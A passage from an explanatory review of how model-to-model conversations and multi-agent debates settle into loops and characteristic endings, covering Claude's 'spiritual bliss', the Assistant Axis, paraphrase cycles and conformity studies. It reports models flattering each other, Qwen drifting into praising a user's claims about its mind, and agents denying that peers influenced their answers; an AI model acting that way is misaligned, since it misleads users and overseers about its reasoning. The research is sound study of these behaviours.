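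The models' conversations ended in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design things. In one conversation, its two instances revised a "Growth Contract", a plan for someone's career, through numbered versions. Each asked the other about its job, though neither had one, until one answered as though it worked in engineering. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing strings of invented cosmic superlatives. Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. After discussing self-awareness, its instances exchanged blank messages, remarked that the silence had become a loop, and said goodbye again.

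Two versions of OLMo, a family of models with openly published parameters, had no characteristic ending. Their conversations covered varied topics and only sometimes fell into loops of farewells, in which each message reworded the same wish about harbours, tides and guiding stars.

GPT-5.2 also fell into a loop when aryaj and colleagues told it to talk about rock climbing. The conversation started with ordinary questions about styles and training, then moved to why a difficulty grade means different things in different gyms. The instances reduced their answer to a slogan, "Grades are local", and repeated it with a second line about gyms having different scales. They agreed completely on a moderate and fairly obvious opinion, which became shorter with each revision but no more extreme.

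The researchers then tried to prevent GPT-5.2's usual ending with a system prompt that forbade frameworks, numbered versions, code and several related habits, and asked for a natural conversation. The instances began with ordinary reflections on being busy but unsatisfied, but by turn 22 they were building a branching system for making decisions. When the researchers combined the same prohibitions with the instruction to discuss climbing, the conversations stayed on climbing in all three runs but became very technical. A reader's friend who knew the sport thought the climbing discussions sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

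Conversations sometimes became strange even when one instance played a human user. A Grok conversation began with a request for spreadsheet help and ended in a frenzied mix of fantasy football, video games, recipes and music. In a Claude conversation, the simulated user said goodbye in increasingly inventive ways, including by describing the laptop closing.

Readers of the post raised several doubts about the method. One pointed out that all five prompts had a "vaguely hippie-ish" tone, which might encourage spiritual or very positive endings, and suggested a clinical prompt that just described the test. The author had also worried about this but expected the wording to make only a modest difference, and cited the climbing conversations. Those conversations partly support the author's view, since they show that GPT-5.2 can loop on an ordinary topic, but they don't show whether the more mystical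 endings would still occur with a neutral prompt.

Another reader questioned whether the Opus 4.5 conversations had used the stated system prompt, since the instances seemed to know at once that they were both AIs. The published code contained an alternative prompt that might explain this. The author's reply did not address the point. The choice of prompt could matter because, according to the same reader, smaller Claude models often struggle to accept that their partner is another Claude unless the system prompt explains the set-up.

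The sample was also small, as the author acknowledged. Even if a model reaches the same end state in all five of its conversations, the 95% lower confidence bound on its true rate of doing so is only about 55%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models differ from one another than of how often any of them reaches a particular end state.

Readers extended the comparison to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One ran about 30 self-conversations from open prompts, and most ended with the instances repeating bullet points, usually about AI or some other technology. Another got similar results, including long exchanges of advice on consulting stakeholders in education. But when the second reader started with an instance that had already taken on a mystical character, the instances ended up exchanging ritual language about stillness and sanctuary. This reader reported that such characters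 rarely emerge in tests, but that conversations reliably end this way once one is present. GPT-4o may therefore have at least two attractors, and an experiment that uses only neutral openings would probably find only one of them.

Another reader estimated repetition by compressing the transcript files, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. The files for Arcee AI's Trinity Large shrank by a factor of 57 and those for the larger Llama 3.3 model by 34, compared with about 10 to 12 for GPT-5.2 and the newer Claude models. The reader called this a crude measure. It detects repeated wording well but would partly miss OLMo's farewells, which say the same thing in new words each time.

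*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal account of one weekend's experiments, also found that two linked Claude instances kept saying goodbye. Other pairs argued about which of them was the real Claude or greeted a human operator they assumed was watching.

### How many end states are extreme opinions

These experiments produced at least nine kinds of ending:

| End state | Where it occurred | What the messages express |
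|---|---|---|
| Cosmic affirmation | Most of Opus 4's conversations by turn 30; 32% of Opus 4.1's | Unity, gratitude and shared consciousness |
| Single emoji | 66% of Sonnet 4.6's; 57% of Opus 4.6's | Little or nothing |
| Talk about being unable to stop | 55% of Mythos Preview's | Comments on the conversation |
| Blank messages | Earlier Claude models; Opus 4.5 | Nothing |
| Repeated farewells | OLMo; some pairs of Claude instances | Courtesies |
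| Endless revision of a plan | GPT-5.2 | Procedures |
| Invented superlatives | Grok 4.1 Fast | Enthusiasm, with no clear claim |
| A repeated slogan | GPT-5.2 on climbing | A moderate opinion |
| Restated bullet points | GPT-4o | General advice |

Only cosmic affirmation resembles an extreme opinion. The other endings are mostly repetition or ritual, and in several of them the messages no longer express a stance. Among the newest Claude models in the April 2026 comparison, emoji exchanges and circular talk about stopping account for more than half of all endings. Grok's superlatives escalate, as did sexual content in some of its conversations, but the language becomes more intense without showing more support for any position.

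Whether cosmic affirmation is group polarization depends on the views the instances started with. Anthropic's system card summarizes separate interviews by an outside organization, Eleos AI Research, which found that Opus 4 expressed uncertainty about its own consciousness by default, but that small changes in prompting could make it insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea. The self-conversations also tended to open with questions and doubts and end with confident statements about consciousness recognizing itself. This looks like movement from near the middle toward one end. However, group polarization requires an initial leaning, and the researchers did not measure one. It is also unclear whether a line of devotional poetry expresses the same thing as a high rating on a question about machine consciousness.

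Anthropic asked Opus 4 to interpret the transcripts. Its response expressed wonder at them, described the exchanges as joyous and concluded that they should continue. This interpretation is weak evidence of what happened, because the interpreter was another instance of the same model and probably shared the tendencies of the two in the transcripts.

A better test would be to ask each instance privately, before and after the conversation, how likely it is that AI systems like itself are conscious. Comparing the answers from pairs told to start out doubtful, pairs told to start out confident, and instances that wrote alone would help distinguish group polarization from drift.

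Another Anthropic experiment comes close to the missing control. Researchers repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", so its partner contributed almost nothing. The model commented on the pattern for about seven turns, then usually settled on a device such as a serial story. It made this more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or the word "hi". The escalation and the final collapse into emoji can therefore occur without another model supplying arguments, agreement or praise.

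## Why self-conversations end where they do

An explanation of these end states has to cover both why a conversation stops developing and why it settles on one kind of text rather than another. These may have different causes. The set-up might produce loops in any model, while each model's training might determine whether the loop consists of mantras, emoji or career plans.

### Small biases that accumulate

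The best-known explanation is that a slight bias builds up over many turns. Scott Alexander proposes it in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by analogy with image generation. Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT the "Distracted Boyfriend" meme and asked it, hundreds of times in a row, to generate the same photo five seconds later. The early images showed how the scene might continue, but the last ones contained only monstrous caricatures of Black people. Much the same happens when ChatGPT is repeatedly asked just to reproduce an image, which it can't do exactly. Alexander suspects that ChatGPT has a very slight bias toward adding diversity, which nobody would notice in one image but which builds up because each image becomes the input for the next.

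On this view, Claude has a similarly slight bias toward spiritual topics. The bias has no visible effect on an answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when two instances have only each other's messages to respond to.

This is closer to drift than to amplification, because the model shifts the conversation in the same direction wherever it started. On a scale from −1 (dismissive of mysticism) to 1 (fully mystical), a shift of 0.02 per message would move a conversation from −0.2 to 1 in sixty messages. Amplification would have made the same conversation more dismissive, because it started below zero.

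Some evidence fits a constant push toward one kind of ending. In *Claude Finds God*, an *Asterisk* magazine interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish about their experiments at Anthropic, Bowman describes writing openings meant to produce the apocalyptic prophecies that other people had posted from conversations between Claude instances. He got almost none, and the conversations turned blissful instead. GPT-4o's conversations fit less well, because their endings depended on whether one instance began with a mystical character.

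Kyle Fish also doubts that self-conversations simply amplify one tendency. They pass from coherent discussion to speculation, then to manic joy and finally to near silence, whereas if the instances reinforced each other's interest in philosophy, their discussions should become ever more philosophical. One of the interviewers made a similar point about mood. If each instance exaggerated the other's mood, the conversation should become more manic, not wind down.

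*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that the property that grows may not be mood but simplicity, self-reference, confidence or being hard to contradict. Growing simplicity would explain why some conversations end in emoji and blank messages, but not why GPT-5.2's plans became increasingly elaborate. Growing confidence doesn't fit Mythos Preview, whose instances kept expressing uncertainty. Almost any ending will match one of the four properties if the choice is made afterward, so testing the proposal requires a prediction made in advance.

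### The assistant's character

Accumulation also requires an initial bias. Bowman attributes this bias to fine-tuning, which taught Claude to steer conversations in a warmer, more curious direction. Alexander adds that a model asked to show certain traits imitates the kind of character who has them, including that character's other traits. Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and the closest familiar character was "kind of a hippie", who also likes to talk about consciousness.

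The blogger nostalgebraist makes a related argument in the essay "The Void". As the *Asterisk* interviewer summarizes it, developers never fully defined the assistant character, so models fill the gap with patterns from human writing and their own guesses about what such a character should be like. Bowman finds this view useful and adds that what models have learned about how language models behave increasingly influences their own behaviour.

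If the character is responsible, self-conversations should end differently for models with different post-training. Claude's endings did change between generations, but Bowman warns that such comparisons are far from controlled experiments because the models differ in their original training data and in several parts of their fine-tuning.

Comparisons between different developers' models complicate the idea that Claude's character is special. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five 60-message self-conversations with each of seven models. Each conversation began with "Hello!" and a prompt that set no task. An AI judge sorted stretches of the conversations into six phases, the last two of which were meditative language and compression into symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last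 two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The Sonnet 4.5 result may not contradict Anthropic's finding that spiritual bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation, because the two studies used different definitions and conversation openings. Anthropic counted only exuberant affirmations and symbols, whereas the six-phase scheme also covers quieter meditative or symbolic text. It is safer to conclude that one exuberant form of the ending disappeared under Anthropic's prompts.

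Another possibility is that models reach bliss because they prefer it. Claude describes the transcripts as joyous, which supports this. But *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* points out that a model can call a state joyous without having steered toward it, and argues that a model following its usual preferences would do something useful, such as writing instructions for a cheap water filter. GPT-5.2, which makes endless plans, fits that description better than Claude, which falls silent.

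### Successive versions of OLMo

The researchers who compared models from many developers suspected that long self-conversations weaken a model's assistant training, and the model falls back on habits from before post-training, such as repeating itself. They tested this on versions of OLMo saved at successive stages of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the better one, and reinforcement learning rewards successful answers.

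| Stage | What the conversations contained |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Repeated bullet points about safety policy, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | The same paragraphs traded back and forth, word for word, in every run |
| Preference training | Programming tutorials, a fantasy story with a developing plot |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing, the glow of the vampire squid |
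| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Zen-like language in four of five runs |

The stages come from more than one version of OLMo, so the table does not follow a single model through training. However, a reader's compression figures for a single 32-billion-parameter version show a similar change. Its transcripts compressed by factors of 17 to 54 during supervised fine-tuning, 16 after preference training and 15 to 17 during reinforcement learning.

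Repetition fades from one stage of post-training to the next, which supports the idea that it is a return to earlier habits. But within supervised fine-tuning, the smaller 7-billion-parameter OLMo became more repetitive. Its transcripts shrank by a factor of 22 at step 1,000, 39 at step 10,000 and 57 at step 30,000. These figures are noisy, since four runs of one step-1,000 version ranged from 17 to 54. Still, if repetition were only a leftover from before post-training, it should have decreased as fine-tuning continued, so supervised fine-tuning may itself teach a model to loop. The zen-like endings are also hard to explain as a leftover because they appeared late.

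A questionnaire provides weak evidence that self-conversation moves models back toward their state before post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked six models how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is, both without any conversation and after a self-conversation. Average scores were higher on all four scales after the self-conversation. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 70B scored lower on three of these scales after post-training than before it, so the six models' scores moved in the opposite direction on those three. But Llama took no part in the conversations, and the opening prompt alone may have caused some of the rise.

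This study measured the models before and after their conversations, which Anthropic's experiments did not do. The models started below the human average and moved toward it whether or not the conversation ended in bliss, though results varied more when it did not. A shift in a common direction looks more like drift than group polarization, but the study had no control in which one instance wrote the same amount alone.

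### The Assistant Axis

Transcripts can't show what happens inside a model as its manner changes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to traits.

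They found the axis as follows:

1. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character.
2. They used another model to discard answers that didn't show the character.
3. They averaged the activations for each remaining character, and did the same for the model's answers as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the characters from the ordinary average.

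The direction is v = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n, where d is the average for the ordinary assistant and each r is the average for one character. In a separate analysis, the characters differed from one another most along nearly the same direction. Analysts and reviewers were at the assistant's end and bards and ghosts were at the other, and the characters were arranged very similarly in all three models.

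Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant's end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved away when users disclosed emotions or pressed them to reflect on their own workings or describe their experience.

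The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends mainly on the message it has just received. In a self-conversation, that message comes from an instance that may already have moved away, so neither instance brings the other back. A practical question might bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing an insider-trading broker, and a series of requests for ordinary explanations returned it to the assistant's range.

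When the researchers pushed the activations of Llama and Gemma strongly away from the assistant's end of the axis, both models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen more often described itself as a human with an invented life. The researchers also pushed two models that had not been post-trained toward the assistant's end, and these models less often described their purpose as spiritual or religious. The opposition between helpful professionals and mystics may therefore come partly from the pretraining text.

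To hold a model in place, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a floor on how far the model can move from the assistant's end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the floor. If the position is 1.5 and the floor is 2, the rule adds 0.5v to h, which raises the position to 2. A position already above 2 doesn't change. In Qwen and Llama, capping activations in several layers at once cut harmful answers to 1,100 role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

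One example resembles the self-conversations about consciousness. A simulated user kept telling Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first but eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen kept hedging. This suggests that movement along the axis helped cause the change in Qwen's claims, although it is only one example.

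A plausible explanation for spiritual endings is that talk about machine experience may move both instances away from the assistant end of the axis, toward a region where some models write mystically. Lu and colleagues did not test this on two instances of the same model. A direct test would measure both instances' positions on the axis throughout a self-conversation, then cap one or both positions and see whether the ending changes.

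### No task and no way to stop

The set-up itself may cause much of the looping. Bowman describes instances discussing a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, thanking each other, and then moving on to bliss. People also thank each other when a conversation is ending, but unlike the instances, they can then leave.

Self-conversations may reach their later stages because the models cannot leave. When Opus 4 instances were free to leave, they did so before the spiritual language began. The comparison changes only this one feature of the set-up. The early exits also count against the idea that Opus 4 was seeking the blissful state.

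Self-conversations can reach characteristic endings even when the models are given a topic. GPT-5.2 looped when told to discuss climbing, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that seven models each settled into their own habits when debating copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics. A topic gives the instances something to discuss, but no result by which they could recognize that they had finished. The coding and editing requests in the Assistant Axis study had such a result and kept models close to their usual manner.

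Models can also fall into loops without system instructions. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models given only a seed sentence often became repetitive. The experiment capped messages at 50 tokens (fragments of text), which cut sentences short and may have encouraged repetition.

The agents keep talking after they run out of things to say because they have no way to end the conversation, but that can't explain why Grok fills the remaining turns with superlatives and Mythos Preview fills them with failed goodbyes.

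### Loops without a conversation

Simpler experiments remove the second speaker and repeatedly feed a model its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two paraphrases of a sentence, though many more were possible. GPT-4o-mini, for example, switched between saying that a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

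The researchers measured this with a score for two-step repetition:

τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. (This τ is unrelated to the floor in activation capping.) A score of 1 means that each text exactly matches the one two rounds earlier. Among the models with clearly reported English results, scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, a single paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32.

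Several attempts to break the cycle only weakened it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice among four prompts | The cycle continued |
| Alternating among four models | The cycle continued |
| More randomness in word choice | The cycle continued until the text became nonsense |
| A prompt demanding more varied grammar | The score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of words with synonyms each round | The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
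| Swapping words in 5% of the text each round | The score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Showing the model the previous paraphrase too | A three-step cycle replaced the two-step cycle |

The last result, that more memory made the loop longer but did not remove it, is especially relevant to conversations, because each instance can read the whole record. The result for alternating models suggests that using a partner from another developer may not prevent a loop either.

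Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to reversibility, since the original sentence is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase and the model can always return to it. Back-and-forth translation, polishing and similar reversible tasks gave scores of 0.65 to 0.87. The method may also have contributed, because the researchers generated ten candidates each round and passed on the most probable. Passing on a random candidate reduced the repetition.

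Repeated rewriting need not settle into a loop when the task keeps changing the text's meaning. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran a small DeepSeek model for 50 steps under each of two instructions, starting both runs from a sentence about music connecting people, and scored similarity of meaning with 1 as the maximum. When the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural, the average similarity between successive versions was above 0.85. Similarity to the original settled at about 0.75, and the text stayed in one region from step 21. When the model had to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea, the average similarity between successive versions was below 0.5, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no stable region formed.

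Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls the outcome. An experiment with one model can't show that the model doesn't matter, and one starting sentence is little evidence that the instruction controls the outcome. Still, the contrast between the two instructions suggests why agreeable assistants might loop. Two instances that restate and polish each other's points are following something like the first instruction, and neither has a reason to negate what the other says.

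### Telephone games and the prior

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied chains in which each agent sees only the previous agent's text. They started chains from 20 human-written texts and ran each chain for 50 steps, with five repetitions for every combination of six models and three tasks (rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, or continuing it). They tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

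To estimate an attractor, they fitted a straight line relating a property's final value to its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 0, chains end at the same value wherever they began, which is the strongest possible attraction. If s is 1, the differences between starting texts remain in full. The attractor lies where the initial and final values are equal, at I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. For example, if I were 0.3 and s were 0.25, the attractor would be at 0.4, and a text starting at 0.8 would end at 0.5.

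Attraction was stronger for open-ended tasks than for rephrasing, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts after many steps also often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing a single answer may not show where a chain will end up. A self-conversation with no task is about as open-ended as possible, which may partly explain why its endings are so consistent.

These attractors resemble the result of a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish, which shows that a chain of Bayesian learners comes to reflect their shared prior. People behave roughly as the theorem predicts. In a 2007 experiment described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), chains of people learning a relationship between two quantities settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever the first learner saw. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context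 Learning* (2024) applies the same method to language models and treats the end of the chain as a measure of the model's prior.

That interpretation relies on the theorem's assumption of random sampling, but *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes random from deterministic decisions in language models. The paraphrase cycles alternate between two texts, whereas a chain that sampled from a broad prior over paraphrases would keep visiting different ones. Choosing the most probable candidate each round favours a few texts, and the instruction to paraphrase stops the model from repeating the most probable one.

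Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the fixed point of a repeated process, which doesn't require assuming that language models have priors as people do. This is also the safer way to interpret self-conversations. If Opus 4's self-conversations end with talk of cosmic unity, that shows where the process leads under those conditions, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 believed in cosmic unity all along.

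### How far the content depends on training

Together, these experiments suggest that looping is a general tendency and that training determines what the loops contain. The first claim is fairly well supported, since loops appear in models from many developers, in paraphrasing and translation, and in Claude models both before and after the exuberant bliss ending disappeared. But Tacheny's negation task produced no loops in 50 steps, and some versions of OLMo kept moving to new subjects throughout their conversations.

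The evidence about content is more mixed. Different versions of OLMo ended in safety bullet points, programming tutorials or zen-like language, depending on their stage of training. But models from four developers reached the spiritual phases in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiment, so one developer's post-training choices cannot fully explain the content. The original training text may be a shared source. The Assistant Axis gives some support for this, since the contrast between professional and spiritual characters already existed in models before post-training.

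We can't separate these influences by comparing Claude generations, because Anthropic changed too much at once. Perez and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of post-training. In their telephone games, fine-tuning could move an attractor and strengthen or weaken it, though they measured properties such as toxicity rather than the subjects a free conversation returns to.

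## Conversations between different models and debates in small groups

In a self-conversation, both speakers have the same habits. When two different models talk, one may draw the other toward its own usual ending, or the conversation may end somewhere between their usual endings. Ko and Geiping examined this by comparing debates between copies of one model with debates between different models. Their main comparison covered Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano.

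Each debate was about one of 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty, zoos or tuition-free college. The researchers told one agent that it was in favor and the other that it was against, and sent both the same neutral opening message. The agents then debated for 20 turns. In another version, two copies of a model discussed the topic without assigned sides.

### Measuring one model's pull on another

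The researchers used a separate model to convert each message into a text embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Similar messages get similar lists, so each list can be treated as a point in space, and the distance between two points shows how much the messages differ. The researchers subtracted the average of all messages on the same topic from each point so that they could compare debates on different topics. An agent's final message was its endpoint.

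Let a and b be the endpoints of models A and B when each debates a copy of itself. When A and B debate each other, they end at a′ and b′ instead. The pull on A is the share of the way from a to b that A has moved:

pull on A = (a′ − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means that A has moved no closer to B's usual endpoint along the line between them, and a pull of 1 means that it has gone the whole way. The dominance of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A. Contraction measures how much closer together the two models end than they would have ended separately:

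contraction = 1 − |a′ − b′| / |a − b|

For example, on a flat map, a might be at (0, 0) and b at (10, 0). If A ends at (2, 3) and B at (5, −1), the pull on A is 0.2 and the pull on B is 0.5, so A's dominance is 0.3. The distance between them has fallen from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50%. The pull doesn't include sideways movement, such as A's shift of three units, which the researchers measured separately.

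They also calculated a separation score, D/W, to check whether each model has its own endpoint region. W is the average squared distance of a model's same-model endpoints from their centre. D is the average squared distance between those endpoints and the endpoints of the closest other model.

### Which models moved

| Model | Separation score | W (spread) | Average pull toward partners | Partners |
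|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.588 | 5 |
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.07 | 0.540 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.517 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.14 | 0.442 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.14 | 0.357 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.30 | 0.266 | 5 |

Every model has a separation score above 1, which Ko and Geiping take to show that each has its own region. But the score can't fall below 1, because D always equals W plus the other model's spread plus the squared distance between the two centres. Two models with exactly the same region would score 2. The study's better evidence is that repeated debates ended in much the same regions, as did discussions without assigned sides, and that grouping the endpoints by model fitted them better than random grouping did.

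The regions are broad, however. The reported figures imply that the centres of Nemotron's and Gemini Flash's regions are about 0.34 apart, while Nemotron's endpoints typically lie about 0.61 from their centre. Ko and Geiping also conclude that where a discussion ends depends more on the model than on the topic. Their method partly builds in this result, because subtracting each topic's average removes much of the difference between topics.

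Mixed pairs ended on average 23.6% closer together than their same-model endpoints. The contraction was largest (68.0%) for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both OpenAI models. Grok and Gemini Flash ended no closer (−1.3%).

Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and dominated all five, although its small lead over Qwen could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it debated only one other model.

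Some of the measured pull may also come from chance. If A's debate with its copy happened to end unusually far from B's endpoint, another run would probably end closer to it even if B had no influence, and the formula would count the difference as pull. This error is largest for models whose endpoints vary most from run to run, and the two models with the highest pull also have the most scattered endpoints. Haiku's endpoints are nearly as scattered, which makes its low pull more striking. Running each same-model debate twice and scoring the second run as if it were a mixed debate would show how much pull appears without any influence.

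### Manner spreads more readily than opinion

A judge model scored the messages for several traits. Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did. Its partners scored an average of 0.15 higher on this trait, on a scale from 0 to 1, when talking to Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. Haiku's partners also picked up its use of bold type and its phrases for ending a conversation.

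Flattery spread from one model to another. It rose by 0.12 in models talking to Gemini Flash Lite, 0.10 in those talking to Qwen 3.5 and 0.08 in those talking to GPT-4o mini. When Gemini and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, they ended up repeatedly thanking each other for their dedication in nearly the same words, without adding arguments.

Most debates became friendlier. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and rebuttals fell from 16% to 6% of argumentative content. Hedging also fell, from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agents sounded more certain as they came to agree. This might suggest that their opinions were becoming more extreme.

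After every turn, each agent rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the discussions without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support. Grok was more favourable than the others, and Haiku stayed below the midpoint. The models' stances did not grow steadily more extreme, even though each agent was talking with a copy that presumably shared its leanings.

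This study is better evidence about group polarization than the transcripts of open-ended self-conversations, because the researchers measured stances directly. Some doubt remains because it had no control condition without discussion and reports only one curve per model. A model that became more favourable on one topic and more hostile on another could therefore appear not to have moved.

When different models debated from assigned sides, they followed no common pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward a neutral position from either side. Some GPT agents that started as opponents came to support the proposal, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

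In Grok's debates, the messages of supporters and opponents became similar in the embedding space while their stances stayed apart. An embedding reflects wording, subject and tone together, so two agents that thank each other in the same phrases end up close together even if they disagree about school uniforms. The endpoint regions therefore largely describe a model's manner rather than its opinions, and a model that moves toward another's region has not necessarily adopted a more radical view.

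### Following a majority that is wrong

On a controversial topic, it's hard to say whether an agent that changes its stance was right to do so. With questions that have known answers, researchers can count how often agents abandon a correct answer and test whether they were persuaded by arguments or by the number of agents who disagreed with them.

The model for such tests is Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people answered an easy question after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this to language models with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. An agent first answered alone. It then answered after six peers, whose answers the researchers had scripted. The peers gave no reasons, so any influence came from their answers alone. These are the results for the largest model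 in each of five families:

| What the peers did | Average share of correct answers lost | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer | 23.5% | 10.0–39.7% |
| Answered earlier questions correctly, then gave the same wrong answer | 31.3% | 15.3–44.4% |
| Answered earlier questions wrongly, then gave the correct answer | 47.2% | 26.6–69.9% |

The benchmark counts all three rows as conformity, but the last is closer to the opposite, because agents with reason to distrust their peers gave up a correct answer that those peers now shared. The peers' earlier errors therefore harmed the agents' answers more than a unanimous wrong majority did.

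Smaller models conformed more easily. When the majority was wrong, Qwen2 7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2 72B. When trusted peers turned out to be wrong, asking agents to double-check cut the share of correct answers that Llama 3 70B lost from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

Agents also did not reliably report their own conformity. Weng and colleagues asked them to explain a sample of answers that had changed under peer influence. Qwen2 72B denied any influence in 253 of 260 cases, while Llama 3 70B acknowledged it in 160 of 254.

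Following a majority can be reasonable, because agreement can be evidence. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time on questions with five options, make independent errors, and choose evenly among the wrong options. When two agree and the third differs, the pair is right about 80% of the time and the lone agent about 13%, so the lone agent should switch. The calculation fails if the two agreeing agents are copies that share a misconception, because the second copy then adds little evidence, and an agent that only counts answers can't tell whether this is the case.

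### Debates in which agents give reasons

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading each other's reasoning. The researchers compared the majority answers before and after the debate.

Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 combinations of group and test. On commonsense questions, it fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on a test of general knowledge in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. But on the same test, a group with one agent from each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, since the researchers used only 100 questions in each run and repeated it five times.

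Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This suggests that the number of agents giving an answer influenced the others, though an agent may also be more isolated on harder questions, where it is less confident. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the loss of correct answers, and in many cases the loss increased.

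Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether debate adds anything to a simple vote. They gave seven tests to groups of five copies of the same model. In the version below, every agent read every other agent's answer:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
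| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a lone agent, but voting on the first answers did better still, and longer debates were worse.

Their explanation treats an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose an agent has six marks for the correct answer and four for wrong ones, a belief of 60%. It hears an answer from a peer with the same belief and adds a mark for that answer. There is a 60% chance that its belief rises to 7/11 and a 40% chance that it falls to 6/11:

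0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

Choi and colleagues prove that debate is a martingale, meaning that the expected belief does not change, whenever an agent's belief matches the average of those it hears. A single debate may make the agents more or less accurate, but on average their accuracy does not improve.

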